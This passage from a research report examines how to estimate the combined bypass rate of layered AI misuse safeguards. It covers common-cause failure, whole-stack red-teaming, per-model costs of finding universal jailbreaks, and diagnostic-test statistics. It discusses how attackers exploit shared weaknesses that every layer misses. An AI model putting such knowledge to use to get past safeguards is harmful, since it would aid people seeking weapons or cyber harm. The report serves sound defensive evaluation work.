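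Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their parameters are "declared rather than estimated". The beta factor of 0.46 comes closest to a measurement. It draws on an earlier study, which found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so nine judges worth two have a correlation of about 0.44. With an assumed miss rate of 10%, the common-shock model then gives a g of 4.6% and a beta factor of 0.46. However, the judges were scoring text rather than auditing agents.

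As a check against data on safeguards, applying the common-shock model to the overlap between Yang's two judges also gives a beta factor of 0.46. The close match is probably partly luck, since it comes from one pair of judges on one set of actions, but it suggests that 0.46 is realistic for some pairs of language-model safeguards.

The results are sensitive to the values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose. In their baseline, an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in its logs. The figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the beta factor and the chance that the team reports what it finds. The ranking of auditors, in which those with fewer shared components catch more, is less sensitive to these values.

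### Can anyone measure the common cause?

Adding dependence to the formula replaces the assumption of independence with a number that someone has to supply. In industry, engineers often choose that number by judgement. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, they work out beta factors with a checklist, and Ghanem and Al-Bander give the usual range for diverse programmable electronics as 0.005 to 0.05. For two layers that each miss 10% of inputs, a beta factor of 0.005 gives a joint miss rate of 1.04%, barely above the 1% expected if the layers failed independently, while a beta factor of 0.46 gives 4.9%.

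Defenders of the approach can reply that multiplying also assumes a value for g, namely zero. That is fair, and trying a range of values will at least show a developer how much the result depends on g. But a result based on a guessed g is no more reliable than the guess. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar position in their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. They thought that independence was untenable, that engineers therefore needed to assess the actual dependence in each system, and that this was hard.

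Overlap between pairs of layers isn't enough to determine g. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which one reviewer misses 10% of faults and two reviewers both miss 4.94%. The common-shock model has a floor on the joint miss rate, so three reviewers all miss 4.65% and nine all miss 4.64%. The other model has no floor and lets difficulty vary smoothly from one fault to the next, so three reviewers all miss 3.20% and nine all miss 0.94%. The data on pairs fit any floor from zero to 4.6%, and a tester would need at least three reviewers on the same faults to tell the models apart. The results for Yang's judges are also compatible with no floor or with one of nearly 5%.

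Removing shared components may help less than the common-shock model predicts. The model treats layers with no shared components as failing independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that this is an assumption, since reviewers with no shared components can still miss the same difficult faults. Separating the effects of shared difficulty from those of shared mechanism in AI systems requires experiments designed for that purpose.

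Very low rates of common-cause failure are even harder to establish. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A common cause that defeats a stack once in a million inputs is about as hard to observe as any other one-in-a-million failure. Modelling is therefore most useful when the common cause is frequent enough to show up in tests, and least useful for supporting claims of extreme reliability.

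### Attackers choose their inputs

The models also assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Eckhardt and Lee state this as a basic assumption, and it is reasonable for a program that reads radar signals. Littlewood and colleagues stress that testing a product with one selection of inputs doesn't let engineers predict how reliable it will be with another, and an attacker changes the selection on purpose.

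In the example with easy and hard inputs, suppose an attacker learns to write only hard ones. Each layer now misses 50% of the attacks, and both miss 25%, ten times the earlier joint rate. Because difficulty no longer varies between inputs, the layers fail independently. The joint rate equals the product of their individual miss rates, and the dependence ratio falls from about 7 to 1. A developer who watched only that ratio would think the stack had improved.

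Common causes are even more vulnerable to this. If g is 0.5%, an ordinary harmful input has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the weakness that defeats every layer. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time, which makes the joint bypass rate for those attacks 100%. g doesn't measure how long the discovery would take. Eslamimehr includes attackers who keep varying their prompts among the threats *SAGE* is meant to withstand, but acknowledges that its experiment used fixed prompts and so left out adaptive jailbreaks.

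He and Yu avoid the problem of input distributions by counting causes instead of estimating probabilities. They ask for the smallest number of separate faults that could together mislead enough reviewers to approve a bad action. If approval requires three of five reviewers, and three of the five rely on the same out-of-date data, that number is one. For a safeguard stack, the equivalent would be the smallest number of weaknesses that together affect every layer.

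This count depends on having a complete list of shared causes. If two reviewers get their information through different interfaces that query the same database, a single database fault can make both fail, but a list that omits the database would count two separate faults. He and Yu tested the idea with calculations and simulations in which they specified the causes themselves. The count also gives a fault that an attacker could exploit in an afternoon the same weight as one that would take a year.

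## The case for testing only the assembled stack

Evaluators can measure a stack's bypass rate directly by attacking the assembled stack and recording what gets through, instead of calculating the rate from its layers. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) calls for red-teaming research to focus on whole systems and realistic attackers.

### Layers that affect one another

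The chain rule treats each layer as either stopping an input or letting it through, but deployed layers often do something else. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect cyber use, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, so the harm a flagged request does depends on that second model. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so the bypass rate of refusal training depends on the account owner's earlier behavior. A developer could measure a separate rate for each situation, but the number of situations grows quickly as layers are combined.

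The share of attacks that a layer blocks can also be a poor guide to what it adds. On Llama-2, an open model from Meta, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an activation probe blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts. Most of those would have failed anyway, so almost the same prompts succeeded with the probe as without it. A filter for improbable text blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would otherwise have succeeded. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) makes the related point that the share of refusals credited to a guardrail, a filter placed around a model, varies with how evaluators run the test.

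Alotaibi and Ahmed also found signs that safeguards interact on harmless prompts. On their main test model, seven safeguards tested one at a time refused 60% of the prompts between them, but the assembled stack refused 83%. If the safeguards had not affected one another, the two figures should have been about equal.

The other main objection to composing rates is that attackers look for inputs that every layer misses, and the tester's set may contain almost none of these. On one test set, McKenzie and colleagues found that attacks designed for a layered pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, while conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time. Testers could measure conditional rates on adaptive attacks too, but producing those attacks requires attacking the assembled stack, at which point testers can count the breaches directly.

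### Measuring effort as well as success

A breach rate doesn't measure how hard attackers had to work. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed on each of two stacks. On the first, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, so an attacker who needs answers to 100 harmful questions must make about 10,000 attempts. On the second, one jailbreak in 100 works on every question, so the attacker needs about 100 attempts to find it and 99 more to ask the remaining questions. A jailbreak like this, which works across a whole range of requests, is called universal, and it makes the second stack about fifty times easier to exploit than the first.

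The difference matters most for harms that require many answers. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it worries less about a single response getting past one layer than about persistent probing, because it expects people seeking biological or chemical weapons to need repeated, tailored help.

The effort needed to break a stack can also distinguish between stacks that all fail eventually. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a similar improvement in some models, with the time needed for a jailbreak rising from ten minutes to seven hours.

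### From red-team hours to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn measurements of effort into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's imaginary developer protects an AI assistant with refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for reported jailbreaks and daily patches. The threat is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

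Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help such a novice would need. Red team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. The developer grades each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. The curve climbs steeply if the member finds a universal jailbreak.

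The developer then feeds the curves into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Work that would have taken r/Q days now takes r/Q + E(r). The model assumes that the novice's chance of success, p, is the same once the same work is done:

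p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

The expected harm per year is

a × D × E[p(T)]

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and T is the time an attacker is willing to spend, which varies between attackers. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

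Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each requires 100 answers. Without safeguards, an attacker gets five answers a day, so an attempt takes 20 days. If half the attackers persist that long and one in ten of those succeeds, there is one success a year. Now suppose evading the safeguards for all 100 requests adds 40 days, so an attempt takes 60. If only one attacker in twenty persists that long and one in ten of those still succeeds, there is one success every ten years. The calculation doesn't use a bypass rate for any layer.

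This approach requires experts to estimate how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do, all of which are hard to know. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all the assumptions conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. The approach replaces guesses about how layers depend on one another with guesses about attackers. It is also hard to apply to harms that take only a few requests.

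The developer keeps testing after release, because a larger pool of attackers may find jailbreaks that the red team missed. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly and made the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, so a promise to respond within one month was enough. That margin depends on the simulation's parameters, and on novices needing a long time to complete an attempt.

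### The components tested separately

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces this safety case, says that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Clymer and colleagues take account bans out of the main test because red-team members who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer tells members when the system would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time to add, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

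This preserves one important form of dependence, because the main test records which jailbreaks attract more bans. But adding a standard delay assumes that the time an attacker needs to replace an account is unrelated to their skill at jailbreaking. Suppose half of attackers need 10 days to find a jailbreak and half need 50, and replacing a banned account also takes half of them 10 days and half of them 50. A developer who adds the average delay of 30 days to everyone's time will conclude that nobody finishes in under 40 days. But a quarter of attackers finish in 20 days if the two skills are unrelated, and half do if the same people are quick at both. This correlation resembles shared difficulty, except that the variation is between attackers instead of between inputs.

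Patching causes a different problem. The developer retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has learned about. A red-team member with a universal jailbreak could get every request in the test fulfilled before the next patch, but a novice could use only a few answers a day. The test therefore applies a patch every 24 hours or after a set number of fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. In the example, that number is three, the most that experts think a novice could use in a day.

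If jailbreaks are too rare to test patching this way, Clymer and colleagues suggest editing one successful jailbreak into several variants and giving them to different members of the red team. This produces more results, but because the variants all come from the same jailbreak, they provide little evidence of how well patching would work against a different kind of attack.

Patching can also fail together with the classifiers, because the developer learns about some jailbreaks when its output classifiers flag them. An attack that evades those classifiers may go unpatched until someone reports it. A separate test of patching would miss this dependence if it started with jailbreaks that the red team supplied. Clymer and colleagues therefore still combine results from parts of the stack, though from far fewer components than a layer-by-layer calculation would.

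The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* are less strict about what to test. Evidence can come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or from testing individual components. Under the principles, developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

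Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, measure attack effort in money in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In June and July 2026, they attacked flagship models from four developers through the developers' APIs, so the results cover each model together with any safeguards the developer runs behind its API.

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. It assembled 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose the other 500. The full test had 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team tried each attack on a few requests first and kept only the promising ones. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

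| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert choices | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The dollar figures depend on how the team defines the cost. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, pays to confirm the promising ones, and stops at the first that works. This estimate is $206, and it discounts near-duplicates so that ten versions of one trick don't count as ten discoveries. The models rank the same under both methods. The figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

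A larger limitation is that Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which don't change in response to the target model's answers. This leaves out adaptive attackers, who are one of the main reasons for testing the whole stack. A good result therefore shows resistance to a range of common techniques, but not necessarily to someone working patiently against one particular stack.

### What developers publish

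OpenAI publishes both single-layer and whole-stack results for GPT-6 Astra. It reports five refusal rates for the model alone, ranging from 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreaks to 98.3%. It also scores its misuse monitor, a two-stage cascade, as a single system.

The outside evaluator SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. That is lower than the refusal rates for the model alone, but the tests used different requests and grading, so the difference doesn't show that the safeguards made Astra weaker. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, which the company then took steps to block. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack, but that is the total for the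 search, not the compute needed for one successful attack.

None of these figures is a conditional bypass rate. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". That is a sensible aim, but neither the refusal rates nor the red-team results can show how far separate training achieves it.

Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1. This finding covers the whole stack but doesn't give a bypass rate, and it depends on what counts as a serious breach. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the earlier Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

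Whole-stack reporting is still uncommon enough that the research organisation GovAI has called for a shared standard. Its paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations largely concentrate on model-level safeguards. The researchers want developers to report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and to assess each major version of a deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

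### When nothing gets through

Defenders of layer statistics can reply that, apart from the statistical limits on what zero breaches can show, a whole-stack test with no breaches gives little information about how close the stack is to failing. Suppose two three-layer stacks each stop all 1,000 attacks in a test. In the first, each attack would have failed against at least two layers. In the second, 300 attacks got past the first two layers before the third stopped them. A new way of disabling the third layer could let those 300 attacks through the second stack but none through the first.

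FAR.AI's results can't rank the models that passed, because their score is a lower limit set by how much testing the team did. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get the same score, over $14,200, although one might be much stronger than the other. All four models get that score for biological threats, including Grok 4.5, which the team estimated at $102 to $206 in the other four areas.

A developer also can't tell from a breach rate which layer to improve. Timm and colleagues could see which techniques worked and on which subjects. Among expert-chosen attacks, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but from outside they couldn't tell whether better refusal training or a better filter had made the difference.

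Testers can often learn which layer blocked an attack while still testing the whole stack. OpenAI told its outside red-teamers which stage had blocked each attack. Without such help, Hackett and Garraghan (2026), discussed in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, could distinguish a guardrail's block from a model's refusal with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. A developer can go further by running every layer on every red-team attack, including those an earlier layer has stopped. The developer can then report breaches of the assembled stack as the main result and use the conditional bypass rates to see which layers contribute most to stopping attacks.

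## What data and statistics the estimate needs

To measure a conditional bypass rate, a tester has to know which inputs are harmful and whether each layer would catch each one. A deployed stack doesn't record all of this, so the tester has to run a separate experiment.

### Collecting the verdicts

The tester first fixes a set of harmful inputs and labels them by some means other than the layers under test. If a layer supplied the labels, every input it missed would count as harmless, and its measured bypass rate would be zero. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study from medical statistics, reports that treating an imperfect test as the truth is a much worse mistake than wrongly assuming two tests err independently.

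The prompt set should include attacks aimed at each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 800 prompts from searches for attacks on each of their seven safeguards in turn and on the unprotected model, so each safeguard faced attacks tuned to the others as well as to itself.

The inputs also mustn't reveal their labels. In Yang's collections, each action had a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. Yang therefore hid the descriptions from the judges. When Yang showed them to one judge as a check, its misses among 87 harmful cloud and infrastructure actions fell from five to none.

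The tester then turns off early stopping, runs every layer on every input, and stores the verdicts in a table with a row for each input and a column for each layer. Any two columns give a two-by-two table like the one in the worked example. Ten columns are enough to calculate the joint bypass rate of all 120 possible three-layer stacks, and collecting them takes about as much work as measuring ten single-layer rates on the same inputs.

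Some layers don't fit this design easily. An output classifier has nothing harmful to classify if the target model refuses, so the tester may have to get an answer from a version of the model without refusal training. If one layer rewrites the prompt, the next layer receives the rewritten version, so the tester has to run the two in sequence.

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide whether an escalation to a human counts as a stop. One of Yang's judges escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions and another escalated only two. Changing the scoring rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in all five cases counting escalations as stops favoured the judge that escalated most. The right rule depends on whether a human would review the case before the action goes ahead. Yang had no data on that and reported every result under both rules.

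The tester should also log which model version answered each call. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, only the field recording which model answered showed the change. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so a difference between the collections could have come from the change of version. Versions can differ a lot in how many harmful actions they miss. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run under slightly different conditions.

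Finally, the tester runs the same inputs on the target model with no safeguards. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, a filter for improbable text and one of the activation probes had identical records on all 800 prompts because neither had blocked anything, and the unprotected model had the same record. Without that comparison, the match could be mistaken for perfect overlap between two very different mechanisms.

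A tester who counts breaches instead of bypasses also needs a grader to decide whether each answer is harmful, and graders make errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grading model changed its breach label in 4.7% of cases when they sent it the same text twice. They therefore graded each distinct answer five times and applied the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent these to a second grader, because counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

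### Why production logs hide the joint misses

Production logs contain many real attacks, but they lack labels for the requests that pass every layer. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, including the 1,000 harmful inputs from the worked example. Layer A stops 950 of the harmful requests and passes 50 to layer B, which stops 30. Human reviewers correctly label everything that either layer stops. The remaining 20 harmful requests reach the target model along with about 99,000 harmless ones, and nobody labels any of them.

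The developer knows that B stopped 30 harmful requests that A had missed. If u more got past both layers, the conditional bypass rate of B given A is

u / (30 + u)

This is 0% if u is 0, 40% if u is 20 and 90% if u is 270, and the log would look the same in all three cases.

Cancer screening has the same problem. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, modelled trials in which patients take a second test after a negative first one. In their example, which resembles mammography followed by MRI, mammography misses 31% of cancers, MRI misses 14%, and both miss the same 9%. MRI therefore misses 29% of the cancers that mammography misses, about twice its overall miss rate.

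The trial's investigators wouldn't see that 29%, because they would count most patients with two negative tests as healthy. In the model, only a tenth of the cancers that both tests miss are ever discovered. The investigators would therefore calculate a conditional miss rate of about 4%, about a seventh of the true rate. Ringham and colleagues also cite a real trial in which both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers. The investigators learned of those 81 only because they had planned an extra follow-up period.

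A developer can fill in part of the table by running B silently on the requests that A stops. In the example, this would show that B also stops 930 of them and misses 20. The developer would then know three of the four cells, but not the number of harmful requests that got past both layers.

It is tempting to estimate the missing cell from the other three. Ecologists do this when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping, a method called capture–recapture. In its simplest form, the method multiplies the two cells where only one layer missed and divides by the cell where both layers stopped the input:

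30 × 20 / 930 ≈ 0.6

The true number is 20. The estimate is so low because simple capture–recapture assumes that the layers miss inputs independently, which is what the developer wants to test.

When two layers both run on all traffic, their logs can show how many harmful requests one catches relative to the other. For example, if layer A stops 950 harmful requests and layer B stops 960, A catches 99% as many as B, regardless of how many both miss. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a large screening study, used such ratios because it had a reference diagnosis only for patients with at least one positive test. The ratio can identify the better layer, but it doesn't give either layer's bypass rate.

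The direct remedy is to label a random sample of the requests that got past every layer. In the example, though, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 of these requests on average to find one that is harmful.

### Two tests and no gold standard

Medical statisticians have studied a harder version of this problem, in which doctors have two imperfect tests and no gold standard, meaning no reliable way to establish who is ill. A test's sensitivity, S, is the share of ill patients it detects, so 1 − S corresponds to a single-layer bypass rate. Vacek showed in 1985 that the chance of both tests missing an ill patient is

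(1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) + cov

where cov is the covariance between the two tests' results among ill patients. This is the independence product plus a correction for dependence. It is 0.018 in the worked example, the gap between 2% and 0.2%.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, explain why the data can't determine this correction. Two tests, each positive or negative, sort patients into four groups. The four counts must add up to the number of patients, so only three of them are independent. Even if the tests err independently, there are five unknowns: the share of people who are ill, each test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects), and each test's specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Allowing for dependence adds two more, one covariance for the ill and one for the healthy.

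Dendukuri and Joseph illustrate this with 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada tested for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 40 of them and a blood test for 125. These counts fit exactly if the stool examination is perfect and 25% of the refugees were infected, if the blood test is perfect and 77% were infected, or if all of them were infected and both tests missed many cases.

One way to choose between them is to add expert opinion about how accurate the tests are. Using such opinion, Dendukuri and Joseph estimated that 76% of the refugees were infected if the tests erred independently, 85% if they might be dependent, and 91% if they were as dependent as possible. The experts' assumptions would influence the estimate even with an infinite number of patients.

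Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, studied a case closer to a production log. In a bowel cancer screening programme, 5,727 people took two tests, but only the 367 who were positive on at least one had a definitive examination. Using expert opinion about the tests' sensitivities, Liu and colleagues estimated that the two tests together missed 19% of cases. With the same patient data, pessimistic assumptions about sensitivity raised the estimate to 60%, and optimistic ones lowered it to 5%.

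Checking which model fits best doesn't establish which assumption about dependence is right. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which five models with different assumptions fitted the data equally well but gave different estimates.

Classical methods need at least four tests to estimate dependence, but a developer with four layers may still be unable to learn the dependence from unlabelled logs. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which were dependent, under 504 combinations of conditions. They then fitted a model that assumed independence and used three standard checks to look for the dependent pair. The checks flagged the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time and the two unrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time. The model also tended to overestimate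 the sensitivity of the dependent tests, typically by about 9 percentage points.

With a labelled set of harmful inputs, the tester doesn't have to estimate how common harmful inputs are or how often the layers stop harmless ones. The remaining unknowns are the two single-layer bypass rates and the covariance. The four counts provide three independent pieces of information, which is just enough to estimate these three unknowns.

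### Measuring the overlap

Several statistics can summarise the completed two-by-two table. In the worked example, A misses 50 of 1,000 inputs, B misses 40, and 20 get past both.

| Statistic | Worked example | If the layers were independent | If A missed everything B missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bypass rate of B given A | 40% | 4% | 80% |
| Dependence ratio | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0 | 0.89 |
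| Odds ratio | 31 | 1 | infinite |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.26 | 2 | 1.04 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros, with a one for each miss. To calculate it from the table, multiply the two cells where the layers agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

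phi = (20 × 930 − 30 × 20) / √(50 × 950 × 40 × 960) = 0.42

Correlations usually run up to 1, but phi can reach 1 only if both layers miss the same number of inputs. A misses 50 and B misses 40, so at least 10 of A's misses can't be misses for B. If p is the lower of the two bypass rates and q the higher, the maximum is

√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))] = √[(0.04 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.96)] = 0.89

The measured phi is therefore 47% of its maximum. Yang reports this percentage alongside phi because a low phi could result from a large difference between the two layers' bypass rates rather than a lack of overlap.

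The odds ratio compares B's odds of missing an input when A has missed it with B's odds when A has stopped it. Of the inputs A missed, B missed 20 and stopped 30. Of the inputs A stopped, B missed 20 and stopped 930. The odds ratio is therefore (20/30) / (20/930) = 31. The capture–recapture estimate was too low by the same factor because that method assumes an odds ratio of 1.

B is 19 times as likely to miss when A misses (40% versus 2.1%), even though the odds ratio is 31. The odds ratio is useful because it stays the same if the tester deliberately collects extra examples of A's misses. For example, doubling the top row of the table to 40 and 60 leaves it at 31.

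Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers express the joint rate as a number of independent layers. The calculation first takes the geometric mean of the single-layer rates, √(5% × 4%) = 4.47%, as the miss rate of a typical layer. It then works out how many independent layers with that miss rate would give the measured joint rate:

ln(joint rate) / ln(geometric mean rate) = ln(0.02) / ln(0.0447) = 1.26

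The two layers are therefore equivalent to about one and a quarter independent ones. The lowest possible value, or floor, is found by replacing the joint rate with the lower of the two single-layer rates. The floor is 1.04 here. It is exactly 1 only if the layers have equal rates, and it rises as the rates move apart. One of Yang's layers, a weak blocklist, missed 86% of harmful actions, and its floors with the judges were between 1.83 and 1.88. Its scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are therefore only weak evidence that it was almost independent of the judges, since they couldn't have been much lower.

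By design, this measure does not reflect how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks get a perfect score of 2 but let through 25% of attacks, while the pair in the worked example scores 1.26 and lets through 2%.

### Why a moderate phi can hide a tenfold error

A phi of 0.42 sounds moderate, yet the independence product in the worked example is ten times too low. Dividing the exact formula for the joint rate by the independence product shows how the two fit together:

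dependence ratio = 1 + phi × √[(1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)) / (P(A) × P(B))]

In the worked example, the square root is 21.4. Multiplying it by 0.42 and adding 1 gives about 10. The square root is large because each layer rarely misses. If the layers were independent, they would almost never miss together, so even a few shared misses are many times the expected number.

The same phi can raise the joint rate by very different factors, depending on the layers' miss rates. A phi of 0.42 would make the joint rate only 1.4 times the independence product if both layers missed half of all inputs, but about 85 times the product if both missed 0.5%. At the rates in the worked example, a phi of just 0.05 would double the joint rate. A low phi is therefore not a good reason to multiply the miss rates of layers that miss few inputs.

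### Which test answers which question

Fisher's exact test checks whether two layers miss the same inputs more often, or less often, than chance would explain. It keeps the totals fixed, at 50 misses for A and 40 for B, and calculates how often a random arrangement would produce an overlap at least as unusual as the one observed. Chance would produce about two joint misses, and the probability of getting the observed 20 is far below one in a billion.

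With many layers, some pairs will look related by chance. Five layers make ten pairs, and ten tests at the usual 5% threshold could give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Yang uses Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. A non-significant result doesn't establish independence, since there may have been too few misses to detect a real association. To support a claim of independence, a tester would have to choose a range of odds ratios close enough to 1 to count as independence and show that the true value lies inside it. Yang tried this for text-matching rules paired with judges, but the data were inconclusive.

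McNemar's test checks whether one layer misses more than another on the same inputs, using only the inputs that exactly one of them misses. In the worked example, A alone misses 30 and B alone misses 20. If the layers were equally likely to miss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time, so the test gives little reason to think that B is better.

McNemar's test does not measure how much the layers' misses overlap. It excludes inputs that both layers miss, so the result would be the same whether they shared no misses or 200. This makes it suitable for comparing two versions of a stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed used it to test a safeguard that queries the model with several altered copies of each prompt. Of the attacks that succeeded in only one condition, 43 succeeded without the safeguard and 15 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

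A tester can use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test to check whether two layers still tend to miss the same inputs after the inputs are sorted into groups, or strata, such as easy and hard.

### Pooling easy and hard inputs

The overlap in the worked example could come entirely from a mixture of easy and hard inputs. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs are hard.

| Inputs | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
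|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Easy | 950 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 2 |

Among the hard inputs, layer A misses 80%, layer B misses 50%, and both miss 40%, exactly the rate expected if they were independent. Among the easy inputs, there are no joint misses, and chance would give almost none. Yet the combined table has ten times as many joint misses as expected under independence, because most of each layer's misses come from the small group of hard inputs.

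The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test sums the expected number of joint misses in each group. The total is 20.2, compared with 20 observed, so the test finds no association within groups. The corresponding odds ratio estimate is 0.93, compared with 31 for the combined table.

Both figures are correct. A developer who wants to know how many attacks from this mixture will get past both layers needs the combined table, where the joint rate is 2% and the conditional rate is 40%. Sorting the inputs into groups doesn't lower these rates, but the figures within each group help explain why the layers overlap. If two classifiers miss the same attacks because they use the same base model, replacing one of them might help. If they overlap only because some requests are hard for any safeguard, a replacement that has trouble with the same requests won't help much.

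Pooling can hide an association as well as create one. When Yang combined three collections of actions, the odds ratio between the text-matching rules and one judge was 0.72, which suggests that each was slightly less likely to miss an action the other missed. Within the collections it was 1.74, which suggests that they tended to miss the same actions, although neither figure was clearly different from 1. A reversal like this can happen if one layer performs badly on a collection where the other performs well.

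A single odds ratio for all groups is a fair summary only if the true ratio is similar in each. Yang checked this with the Breslow–Day test, and one of the ten pairs failed. That pair included the judge that had switched model versions partway through, so that layer was not the same in every collection.

Sorting inputs by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) shows that a yes-or-no trait creates the most dependence between two medical tests when it strongly affects both, so a tester who overlooks such a trait can leave much of the overlap unexplained. Alotaibi and Ahmed measure difficulty by how often attacks succeed against the unprotected model. Yang counts how many layers miss the input, excluding the two being compared because their own misses would otherwise help define the groups.

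Yang estimated that difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure difficulty and how escalations were counted. The rest could come from a shared mechanism or from differences in difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

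## Estimating from few successful attacks

In the worked example, layer B's conditional bypass rate of 40% came from a test of 1,000 attacks. Layer A stopped 950 of them, so only the remaining 50 can be used to estimate how often B misses what A lets through. If A let through a tenth as many attacks, the same test would leave only about five.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, sets the upper limit at the rate where the observed count or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit at the rate where the observed count or more would have the same chance.

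| Rate | Count | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
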